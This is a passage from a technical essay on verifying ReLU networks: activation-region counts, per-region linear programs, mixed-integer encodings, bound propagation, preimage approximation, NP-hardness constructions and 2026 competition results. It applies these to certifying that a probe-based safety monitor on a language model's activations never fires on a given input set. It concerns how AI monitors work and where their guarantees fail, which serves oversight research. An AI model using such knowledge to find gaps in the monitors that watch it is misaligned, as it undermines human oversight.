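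A large total also matters little if X touches only a small fraction of the regions. Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, bound the number of regions near an input. If the boundaries of I neurons cross a small convex neighbourhood of the input, the neighbourhood contains at least I + 1 regions. If each boundary crosses as a single flat piece, and the pieces are in general position, it contains at most R(I, d) regions, where R(I, d) is Zaslavsky's formula with I in place of n. In the MLP layer with 16,384 neurons, a neighbourhood that 20 boundaries cross contains at most 2^20 regions, about a million, because each of the other 16,364 neurons stays either on or off throughout it.

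For a single layer and a ball around one vector, a verifier can compute I directly. A neuron's boundary lies at a distance |z|/‖w‖ from the vector, where z is the neuron's pre-activation at that vector and ‖w‖ is the length of its weight vector. The boundary crosses the ball if this distance is smaller than the radius. Wei and colleagues use the same relationship to add regions. They penalise large pre-activations early in training, which pulls boundaries towards the data and makes the network more flexible there. A developer who wanted proofs that need less computation might try penalising small pre-activations instead.

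Even inside X, a verifier may not need to handle each region separately. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) compared the density of regions with a direct measure of nonlinearity. Once networks grew past the size at which overfitting was worst, their regions became more similar and their functions less nonlinear. If a thousand neighbouring regions have nearly the same affine formula, one slightly loose bound may cover all of them.

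Having few regions does not guarantee an easy proof either. The two-layer network built from a logical formula has only one region under the merged definitions if no assignment satisfies the formula. But proving that this network's output never rises above zero amounts to proving that the formula has no solution, which is one way to see that verification itself is NP-hard.

### What the count does bound

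The time needed to enumerate activation regions does depend on how many of them X touches. A program that visits every region needs at least one step for each, so a count of 10^4,000 rules out enumeration. Serra and colleagues published the first exact counts for trained networks, which classified handwritten digits and had 22 hidden neurons. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions in larger networks by looking only along lines and planes. Their program, which splits regions neuron by neuron, also works in higher dimensions, but it becomes slower because the number of regions grows like N to the power of the dimension.

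Beshkov avoids the explosion in the number of regions by listing only those that contain at least one data point, which can't outnumber the data points. That suits his purpose of studying the shape of data inside a network. It would not certify a monitor, because an input that triggers the monitor may lie in a region with no data points, and he expects such regions to far outnumber those with data points in most practical networks.

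Other enumeration programs start in one region and step across its faces to the neighbours. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that for almost all weights a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, whatever the width or depth of the network. For example, three lines in general position divide the plane into seven regions with nine edges, each shared by two regions, so the average is 18/7, or about 2.6, which is below the limit of 4. For the language-model layer the limit is 8,192, so on average at least half of the 16,384 inequalities that define a region are redundant. Gaines and Bi also prove that the number of steps between any two regions has an upper limit that does not depend on the input dimension, although the number of regions grows exponentially with that dimension. Each region is therefore fairly simple and not necessarily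 far from any other, but the enumeration is long because the program has to visit so many regions.

When X is convex and touches few activation regions, a walk from region to region can reach all of them and give an exact answer with little computation. This guarantee depends on counting activation regions before any are merged, because the count after merging can be one even when the problem is hard. A high count does not guarantee that the problem is hard, since a verifier may be able to settle many regions with a single bound.

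## Exact tests of whether any input reaches a flagged region

According to premise 3, a computer can decide whether any input in X reaches F if linear inequalities describe both sets. The most direct procedure solves one small optimisation problem for each activation region. X may overlap far too many regions for this to be practical, so researchers have developed other exact methods that can often check many regions at once.

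### One linear program per region

Within an activation region the activations are h(x) = Mx + c, so a linear probe's score w·h(x) + b is an affine function of x. The verifier finds the highest score among inputs in both X and the region. Since linear inequalities define both sets, this is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear function under linear inequalities. If the highest score exceeds the threshold, the input that attains it is a counterexample; otherwise, no input in that part of X triggers the flag. Solving the program for every region that X touches gives either a counterexample or a proof that no input in X triggers the flag, so the procedure is sound and complete.

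The two-neuron example needs four linear programs, one for each triangle of the square.

| Triangle | Score | Highest score | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2x₁ | 2 | the whole edge x₁ = 1, including (1, 0) |
| top | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | (1, 1) |
| bottom | x₁ − x₂ | 2 | (1, −1) |
| left | 0 | 0 | everywhere |

No input in the square scores more than 2, so a monitor with threshold 2.5 never flags one. With threshold 1.5 the property is false, and the input (1, 0), which scores 2, is a counterexample.

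These results are easy to check by hand. In the top triangle, adding the inequalities x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. Whenever a linear program has a finite maximum, the bound can be proved this way, by multiplying the given inequalities by suitable nonnegative numbers and adding them. If a verifier stores these multipliers for each region, a much simpler program can check the bounds without relying on the solver. That program must also check that the listed regions cover all of X.

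Flagged regions defined by several inequalities take little extra work to test. If the monitor raises its flag only when two probes both fire, the verifier checks whether any input satisfies all the inequalities for X, the linear region and both probes. If either probe is enough to raise the flag, the verifier checks each one separately.

### Computing the whole reachable set

A verifier can also carry X forward through the network to compute the reachable set, which is the set of all activation vectors that inputs in X produce. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) does this one layer at a time. The method applies the layer's affine map to each polyhedron, cuts the result into pieces on which no coordinate changes sign, and sets the negative coordinates to zero. (The paper's printed formula for pieces with both positive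 and negative coordinates omits the zeroing step, although its illustration includes it.) Each resulting piece is a polyhedron, so the exact reachable set at any layer is a union of polyhedra.

In the two-neuron example, the affine map turns the square into a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The ReLU leaves the quarter where both coordinates are positive unchanged. This quarter is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The ReLU flattens two other quarters onto edges of this triangle and shrinks the last one to the origin. The reachable set is therefore the triangle, on which h₁ + h₂ is at most 2.

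Computing the reachable set takes more work than getting a single yes-or-no answer, but the set does not depend on the probe, so a developer with a hundred probes on one layer can compute it once and compare each flagged region with it. A verifier that starts from a layer's own input space also needs this set, which contains the vectors that real inputs can produce there.

The obstacle is the number of polyhedra, since every layer can cut each polyhedron again. Xiang and colleagues tried their method on a network with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons, with random weights. Its 49 neurons have about 5.6 × 10^14 possible on/off patterns, but the reachable set for a cube of inputs consisted of only 1,250 polyhedra. Computing them took 1,238 seconds on a personal computer, or 705 seconds using its four cores in parallel.

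### Leaving the on/off choices to a solver

Instead of listing polyhedra, a verifier can describe the whole network in one system of constraints. It first computes bounds l and u for each neuron, so that the pre-activation z lies between l and u for every input in X. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and its output a equals z. If u is at most 0, the neuron is always off and a = 0. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, and the verifier gives it a binary variable δ, which is 1 for on and 0 for off, with four inequalities:

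a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

When δ = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force a = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. When δ = 0, the first and third force a = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The inequalities therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. Maximising the score under the constraints of all neurons is a mixed-integer program, with one binary variable for each unstable neuron.

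With k unstable neurons there are up to 2ᵏ cases, but solvers use branch and bound, which rarely goes through them all. The solver first lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program whose maximum is at least the true one. If this maximum is below the threshold, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver picks a neuron, sets its δ to 0 and then to 1, and bounds each case separately.

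In the two-neuron example, both pre-activations lie between −2 and 2. The first linear program gives a maximum of 3, which is too high to certify the threshold of 2.5. With the first neuron off, the maximum falls to 2, which certifies both the left and bottom triangles. With the first neuron on, the maximum is still 3, so the solver also splits on the second neuron and finds a maximum of 2 in both cases. It solves five linear programs, one more than the direct method. In a larger network, however, a single linear program of this kind may certify an enormous number of regions.

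The bounds l and u strongly affect the running time. With bounds of −10 and 10 on both pre-activations, the inequalities would still be correct, but the first maximum would be 11. Tighter bounds also leave fewer neurons unstable. The tool that won the 2026 verification competition uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, and Ladner and colleagues note that it combines the encoding with tight bounds on the intermediate layers.

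Another family of exact methods grew out of programs that decide whether a logical formula has a solution. The best-known early example, Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017), extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. The solver may violate a ReLU constraint and repair it later, and it splits a neuron into its on and off cases only if repeated repairs fail.

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes NeuralSAT, a later tool for fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks. It uses a true/false variable to represent whether each neuron is on or off. A logic solver assigns values to these variables, and a second solver checks whether the resulting linear inequalities have a common solution. When they don't, a solver of this type can record the conflict as a new rule. For example, in Sattelberg and colleagues' network, ReLU(x₁ +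 x₂) can never be on while ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) is off. A rule against this combination excludes a quarter of all on/off patterns, however many other neurons a network has.

### Why some networks defeat every method

Katz and colleagues also proved that reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks. An activation pattern is enough to prove that some input in X reaches F, because a checker can confirm it by solving one linear program. A counterexample for a monitor is therefore always easy to check, but a proof that no input in X reaches F may have to list exponentially many cases, which can make it too long to write down.

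The other half is that reachability is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas of a simple form. Such a formula is a list of clauses, each with three variables or negated variables, and a solution makes at least one item true in every clause. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) uses the formula

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄).

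To turn the formula into a network, each variable X becomes an input x between 0 and 1, and "not X" becomes 1 − x. For a clause whose three items have values r₁, r₂ and r₃, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃), which equals 1 if at least one item is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The formula has a solution if some input made of zeros and ones gives 1 for every clause.

Setting every input to 1/2 gives every clause of any formula the value 1, so the network must exclude fractional inputs for this construction to work. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* adds the condition x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which holds between 0 and 1 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

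A more recent construction needs no extra condition. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), the network represents X and "not X" by

2ReLU(x − 1/2) − 2ReLU(x − 1) and 2ReLU(1/2 − x) − 2ReLU(−x).

The first is 0 up to x = 1/2 and rises to 1 at x = 1. The second falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1/2 and stays there. They are never positive together, so a fractional input cannot make a variable both partly true and partly false. For each clause, the network adds the clause's three values and caps the sum at 1. Its score is the total over all m clauses, and some input scores above m − 1 exactly when the formula has a solution. In the example, the input (0, 1, 1, 0) scores 3, and the input with 1/2 everywhere scores 0.

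This flagged region needs only one linear inequality, so deciding whether any input reaches it can be NP-hard even when the monitor is a linear probe with a threshold. The network can also be small, since encoding a formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses takes only 3,200 ReLUs, although the formula has 2^300 possible assignments.

The floating-point paper used its version of the construction to turn logical formulas of various sizes into 96 test problems for verifiers. The 2026 competition included a set of such problems called SAT ReLU. These problems are useful tests because a verifier's answer can be checked against the result of running an ordinary logic solver on the original formula.

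*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that adding a little random noise to the carefully chosen weights of these networks would not make them easy to verify. The proof starts from formulas that either have a solution or have at least a tenth of their clauses violated by every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is also NP-hard. The difference between their scores grows with the number of clauses, so the proof can tolerate some noise in the weights.

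### Neural barrier certificates

Exact methods can still work well on particular problems. Region enumeration has had its clearest success in control engineering, where researchers use small ReLU networks to prove that a machine stays out of unsafe states.

The state x of such a machine, for example a spacecraft's position and velocity, changes at a rate f(x). A barrier certificate is a function b of the state that meets three conditions: b is at least 0 at every starting state, b is negative at every unsafe state, and a machine that starts where b ≥ 0 stays there. The machine can leave this safe set only by crossing its boundary, where b = 0, so the verifier needs to check the third condition only in the activation regions that the boundary passes through. In each region, b has a constant gradient w, and the condition is that w·f(x) is at least 0 on the boundary. If f is linear, checking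 this again takes one linear program per region.

*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) covers machines whose controller can choose an input u to keep the state safe. Its program divides the state space into small boxes and computes bounds on b in each. It keeps the boxes where b might be 0, lists the possible activation patterns there, and uses linear programs to discard patterns whose regions never meet the boundary b = 0. It then checks the remaining regions and the places where they meet.

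The places where regions meet matter because b has kinks there. In one of the paper's examples, b = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, so the safe set is a diamond, and the state changes at the rates x₁ + u and −x₁ + 5x₂. At the top corner, (0, 1), the formula for b on the right-hand side requires u ≤ −5, while the one on the left-hand side requires u ≥ 5. Each side passes the test separately, but no controller can satisfy both conditions at the corner, so the state leaves the safe set.

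The table gives some of the largest networks in each dimension.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions on the boundary | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one of 1,024 neurons | 548 | 108 seconds |
| 2 | two of 512 | 1,150 | 620 seconds |
| 3 | two of 64 | 6,545 | 3.3 hours |
| 6 | three of 32 | 207,405 | 3.9 hours |
| 8 | one of 16 | 37 | 35 seconds |

A layer of 1,024 neurons can divide the plane into as many as 524,801 regions, so checking only the 548 on the boundary saves a lot of work. The general-purpose logic solvers dReal and Z3 do much worse. Given three hours for each of 16 networks with two or eight inputs, dReal finished three and Z3 finished one. The new method spends most of its time finding the boundary regions rather than checking them. For the network with six inputs, finding them took 12,108 of the 13,906 seconds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the dimension of the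 state affects the running time more than anything else.

*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* improves on this method for machines without a free control input. It proves that, for these machines, it is enough to check each boundary region separately. The earlier method also had to check combinations of regions that meet, and n regions that share a point have 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. The new program finds one boundary region by repeatedly halving a line segment between a point where b is positive and one where it is negative. It then steps across the faces that the boundary crosses until it finds no new regions.

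The paper compares the two methods on 24 certificates with two to six inputs. The new method proved or refuted all of them, while the older one could verify only five, all with two inputs. The new method was also faster in every case but one. For a network with three inputs and 32 neurons, it took 5.3 time units against 135.2 (presumably seconds, though the results table gives no unit). Running times still rose steeply with the number of inputs. The new method needed 19,842 units for a network with six inputs and 20 neurons, but only 95 for one with two inputs and 96 neurons in one layer.

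A verifier could use the same idea for a monitor. Suppose X is connected and contains at least one input that the monitor does not flag. Because the score is continuous, X can contain a flagged input only if the surface where the score equals the threshold passes through X. The verifier could start at any point on this surface, follow it from region to region, and check that the surface never enters X. The 2025 paper uses essentially this test to show that the safe set contains no unsafe states.

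However, the surface may consist of several separate pieces, and a walk along one never reaches the others. A monitor's certificate has to account for every piece, because one that the verifier missed could enclose flagged inputs inside X. A barrier certificate needs only one suitable piece, since a single closed boundary around the starting states is enough to protect the machine. Covering X with small boxes, as in the 2023 method, would find every piece, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with dimension. Ten divisions along each axis give a million boxes for six inputs and 10^4,096 for the 4,096 inputs of a language-model layer.

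### Describing the inputs that trigger a flag

When a flagged region F is reachable, a developer may want more than one counterexample. The preimage of F is the set of all inputs in X that lead to F. Like the reachable set, it is a union of polyhedra, at most one for each activation region. Computing it exactly is slow; for a network with two inputs and 20 neurons that chooses a parking space, the exact method took almost an hour for each of the four choices.

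One flagged input is enough to find part of the preimage. All inputs in the same activation region whose score under that region's formula is above the threshold are also flagged, and they form a convex set. *Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks* (Dingliwal, Pareek and Arora, 2020) enlarges such sets by dropping unnecessary on/off conditions. The method allows the true score to fall below the region's formula by up to a small amount ε and raises the threshold by ε to compensate. On a diabetes-prediction network with 22 hidden neurons, the enlarged sets contained more training examples than an earlier method's for 50 of 127 starting points.

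Most recent work approximates the preimage instead. An under-approximation contains only flagged inputs but may miss some, while an over-approximation contains every flagged input but may include others. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) computes an under-approximation from a linear function that never exceeds the score on X. Wherever this function is above the threshold, the score must be too. A linear function that is never below the score gives an over-approximation in the same way.

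In the two-neuron example, the score is always at least 2x₁ and at most x₁ + 2. For threshold 1.5, the lower bound shows that every input with x₁ > 0.75 triggers the flag, which accounts for 89% of the preimage's area. The upper bound shows only that every flagged input has x₁ > −0.5, a set more than five times as large as the preimage. To improve these approximations of the preimage, the program splits X into two parts, either at a value of one input or at the boundary of one neuron, and computes new linear bounds for each part. Splitting on both neurons would make both approximations exact here.

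Which approximation is useful depends on the claim.

| Claim about the inputs in X | Approximation to compute | What proves the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None of them triggers the flag | over | it is empty |
| Some of them trigger the flag | under | it is not empty |
| All of them trigger the flag | under | it covers X |
| At most 1% of them do | over | its volume is at most 1% of X |
| At least 90% of them do | under | its volume is at least 90% of X |

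The last two claims are weaker than a certificate, but they can be informative where no certificate exists. They treat all parts of X as equally likely, although real inputs are not. In practice the programs also estimate volumes from random samples. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a classifier of handwritten digits. A leading verifier failed to prove within its 300-second limit that the label stays the same when every pixel may change by up to 0.04. In three seconds, the paper's tool found two polytopes of correctly classified images that cover an estimated 100% of the input set. Because that estimate comes from sampling, it does not rule out a small gap.

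PREMAP is much faster than exact computation. For the parking network, it took about one second to find an under-approximation with 95% of the preimage's volume and about another second to find an over-approximation with 108% of it. For a network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 neurons, an under-approximation that covered 75% took up to ten minutes and used 677 polytopes. The largest networks in these tests were the digit classifiers, with 784 inputs and six layers of 100 neurons. For images this large, PREMAP splits on neurons because splitting on pixels would take too much memory and time.

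Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) present PREMAP2, a successor to PREMAP, in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. It chooses better neurons to split and tightens the bounds after each split. They tested it on classifiers of traffic signs, with X containing every way to recolour a small patch of a 32 × 32 image. They aimed to find, within ten minutes, an under-approximation with at least 90% of the preimage's estimated volume. PREMAP2 succeeded in 85% of cases for a fully connected network and 70% for a convolutional one, compared with 50% and 36% for PREMAP. The convolutional network has 28,800 neurons in its first layer alone, but the patches measure at most 6 × 6 pixels, so at most 108 colour values vary.

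One of the paper's other experiments comes close to certifying a monitor. A network with two inputs and two layers of 200 neurons has an extra output that flags unusual inputs. PREMAP2 computed an over-approximation and an under-approximation of the set of inputs that the network treats as normal. The network is certain to flag any input outside the over-approximation and certain not to flag any input inside the under-approximation. The two computations took 2.9 and 6.9 seconds without a graphics processor. Inputs between the two approximations are undecided, but further splitting can shrink that set.

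## Approximate proofs and the size of network they can handle

Exact methods slow down when X touches many activation regions. An approximate verifier replaces the reachable set with a larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set lies outside the flagged region F, so does the reachable set, and the proof is done. If the larger set overlaps F, the overlap may contain only vectors that no input in X produces, so the verifier returns "unknown". This makes the verifier sound but incomplete. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes such verifiers as the usual choice for large networks.

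The verifier builds the larger set one layer at a time. Each step is sound if its output set contains every value the layer can produce from the input set (*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, 2026). If every step is sound, the final set contains all reachable activations, however many layers there are.

### Intervals, triangles, lines and zonotopes

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, stores only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. In the two-neuron example, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, so both pre-activations lie between −2 and 2, both outputs between 0 and 2, and the score h₁ + h₂ between 0 and 4. The true maximum is 2. No input gives a score of 4, because h₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h₂ only at (1, −1), but separate intervals don't record which values occur together. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with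 Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* uses the same two sums to show that this loss occurs even without a ReLU. Adding x₁ + x₂ to x₁ − x₂ gives 2x₁, which is at most 2, but interval bounds give a maximum of 4.

The triangle relaxation keeps track of how each neuron's output depends on its input. If the pre-activation z of an unstable neuron lies between l and u, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU is a triangle with the sides

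a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Letting δ take any value between 0 and 1 in the mixed-integer encoding gives these inequalities. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper inequality is a ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding this bound for the two neurons gives a score of at most x₁ + 2, which never exceeds 3. At the input (1, 0), the triangles allow both neurons to output 1.5, although each actually outputs 1.

Maximising a score over all these triangles requires a linear program with variables for every neuron, which is slow to solve for large networks. Linear bound propagation avoids the solver by bounding each ReLU with one line above it and one below. It works backwards from the score to the input, replacing each neuron with its upper line if its coefficient in the score is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative. The result is a single affine function of the input that is never below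 the score, and its maximum over a box has a simple formula.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presents an early version of this method. Like the exact formula for an activation region, its recursion multiplies the weight matrices together with a diagonal matrix for each layer. A neuron that is always on still gets the entry 1 and one that is always off still gets 0, but an unstable neuron gets the fraction u/(u − l). The product therefore gives one affine bound that covers every region in X.

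CROWN, the best-known method of this type, can use a different slope for the lower line, because any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 never goes above the ReLU. In the example, slopes of 1 give a lower bound of −2 on the score, slopes of 1/2 give −1, and slopes of 0 give 0, which is exact. A refinement, α-CROWN, searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent. It doesn't improve the upper bound of 3 here, because that bound uses only the upper lines.

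Zonotopes carry a whole set forward instead of bounding one score. The input square has its centre at the origin and two generators, so x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, where each ε can take any value between −1 and 1. An affine layer turns a zonotope into another zonotope with no error. A ReLU does not, so each unstable neuron adds a generator that represents the approximation error, as Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. In the example, each ReLU's output lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1, which the zonotope expresses as z/2 + 1/2 + ε/2 with a new ε for each neuron. The score becomes

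x₁ + 1 + ε₃/2 + ε₄/2,

which lies between −1 and 3. The x₂ terms have cancelled because both neurons share the coefficient ε₂, so the zonotope retains some of the correlation that intervals lose. Like the exact reachable set, one zonotope serves every probe on a layer, whereas linear bound propagation needs a backward pass for each probe, although it can run these together.

Weng and colleagues compared their bounds with exact results from Reluplex on small networks. Their method certified a radius around each input that was one-third to one-half of the true radius, and it ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. On a single processor core, it handled networks with over 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one for every network with n neurons, when distance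 is the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.

### Splitting only where a bound is too loose

None of these bounds proves that the score stays below 2.5. Branch and bound can finish the proof with the same splits as the mixed-integer solver. It splits on the first neuron. Where that neuron is on, the upper bound, 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, still reaches 3 at (1, 1), so it splits that case on the second neuron.

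The finished proof has three leaves, or cases that need no further split, although the square contains four activation regions. A leaf fixes some neurons and relaxes the others, so it covers every region that agrees with the fixed choices. If 50 neurons are unstable and a leaf fixes ten of them, it may cover 2^40 regions, about a trillion, with a single bound. Each split follows a neuron's boundary, but the verifier stops splitting a case as soon as its bound is low enough. In the worst case, it continues until every neuron is fixed and each leaf is a single region.

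A split also provides a new inequality, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 where the first neuron is on. A linear program could use this inequality directly, but solving one for every leaf takes a long time. β-CROWN instead subtracts a multiple of the inequality's left-hand side from the bound. Suppose we want to show that the score is never negative where the first neuron is on. With a slope of 0 for the second neuron, the score is at least x₁ + x₂, which can be as low as −2 in the square. On this side of the split, subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) with any β ≥ 0 can only lower the bound, so it stays valid. With β = 1, the bound becomes 0 everywhere.

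The program adjusts β and the slopes together. Since these calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, a graphics processor can bound thousands of leaves at once. In one test from the *Scaling* paper, the verifier processed 49,888 subproblems in ten rounds.

### Results of the 2026 competition

The 2026 verification competition shows what these methods can do in practice. Eleven teams entered 13 tools, which the organisers ran on cloud computers of equal cost with a time limit for each problem. The main track had 3,373 problems across 24 benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second with 3,108. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, solved 2,679, and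 NeuralSAT solved 2,637.

One entry, SuperSimple, served as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and if these fail it gives up instead of branching. It solved 1,551 problems, but only 544 of these were proofs. The gap between SuperSimple and the entries that branch overstates what branching adds, because the designers of some benchmarks had removed the properties that plain CROWN can prove. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 problems.

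The table gives the winner's results on eight of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a photo classifier | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
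| TinyImageNet photo classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| SAT ReLU (encoded logical formulas) | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

VGG-16 is the largest network, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change. The image generators and lattice networks have at most tens of millions of parameters and five inputs. Success on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a verifier can handle a network of the same size with a broad input set. On the photo classifiers, which have a few million parameters and thousands of varying inputs, the winner left 12% to 20% of the problems unsolved.

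Some of the aircraft properties originally took days or never finished, but three tools now solve all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each. Four tools solved every SAT ReLU problem, so instances of this size are not difficult, even though the general problem is NP-hard. But no tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which contain functions that jump between −1 and 1.

A language model such as Llama 3.1 8B has about 58 times as many parameters as VGG-16, and its prompts vary in thousands of dimensions per token. The competition gives good support for premise 4, the claim that the computation is feasible, for narrow input sets and networks with up to a few million parameters, but no support for broad input sets and networks the size of a language model.

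### Why proofs fail on larger problems

The difficulty of a proof depends more directly on the number of unstable neurons than on the number of parameters. Every method except plain intervals represents a stable ReLU exactly, while each unstable ReLU makes the bound looser and may need a split. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function, so the same properties hold but are harder to prove. The competition included 120 problems on such networks and their originals. SuperSimple solved 52 of them and NeuralSAT 108, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120.

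The number of unstable neurons depends on how wide X is. If X in the earlier two-neuron network is a square that extends r from (0.8, 0) in each direction, both pre-activations lie between 0.8 − 2r and 0.8 + 2r, so both neurons stay on as long as r is at most 0.4. Up to that point, the triangle relaxation gives the exact maximum, 1.6 + 2r. At r = 0.6, both neurons are unstable, and the relaxation gives 3.0, while the true maximum is 2.8.

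Properties that cover the whole input space and compare pairs of inputs are even harder to verify. Athavale and colleagues study global robustness, which requires that any two similar inputs get the same label whenever the classifier is confident about both. Earlier work had verified a closely related property only for networks with up to 15 ReLUs. Athavale and colleagues use a zonotope method that tracks two inputs and the difference between them. It handles one network with 500 ReLUs and another with six layers of 50 ReLUs each, with up to 561 input dimensions, whereas tools for local robustness handle thousands of neurons.

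Depth matters because each layer's relaxation uses the bounds from earlier layers, so errors compound. In the *Scaling* paper, using intervals in place of CROWN for some intermediate neurons moved the final bounds by up to about 6 in a network labelled 256×4, and by almost 800 in a deeper one labelled 256×6. The bounds were still sound, but bounds this loose would rarely prove anything. Methods that give tighter bounds on small networks may also lose their advantage on larger ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that CROWN did better than intervals on small models but worse on GPT-2.

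Memory sets a separate limit. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons has about 4 GB of weights, and bounding a network with this one hidden layer took 26.8 GB on a single graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* tests two ways to divide the work between two processors:

- **Tensor parallelism** splits both the weights and the matrices of the backward pass. It halved the peak memory to 13.5 GB per processor, but in deeper networks it relied on the interval substitution that caused the errors described above.
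- **Fully sharded data parallelism** stores half of the weights on each processor and assembles each layer's full matrix only when it is needed. Its bounds were identical to those from one processor, down to the last bit, and it reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

Once branching starts, the verifier has to store a separate set of slopes for every subproblem. For one network with 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 GB. More processors could hold more slopes and bound more subproblems at once, but each additional unstable neuron can double the number of subproblems.

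### Training networks that are easier to verify

Certified training adjusts a network's weights so that the bounds on its output are tight. At each training step, the program bounds the network's worst output over a small set of inputs around each example and penalises the network if the bound is too high. A popular variant, MTL-IBP, combines a penalty from interval bounds with a penalty from the worst input that an attack can find, because training on interval bounds alone restricts the network too severely.

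For the competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties of each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties. The table shows the four CIFAR-10 networks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a proof that no change of the given size alters the label.

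| Allowed change per colour value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, possibly because the verifier timed out on some queries. If the property held in every query that timed out, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard network. The two networks cannot be ranked until a verifier resolves those queries.

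Certified training lowers accuracy. Ordinarily trained networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 57% for the networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255. A developer could train a small monitor network this way without changing the model it reads. But most of the looseness in a monitor's certificate would come from the model's layers, and tightening the bounds there would require training the language model itself for verifiability, which would probably make it somewhat less capable.

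### Proofs about real numbers and models that round

The bounds above assume exact arithmetic, but both the verifier and the deployed network round their results. The verifier's rounding could turn a true maximum of 2.5001 into a computed bound of 2.4999. Some tools, such as PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor, keep their bounds valid despite this rounding. The deployed network's rounding still has to be handled, and Szász and colleagues argue that bounding its outputs takes significantly more computation than bounding the outputs it would have under exact arithmetic.

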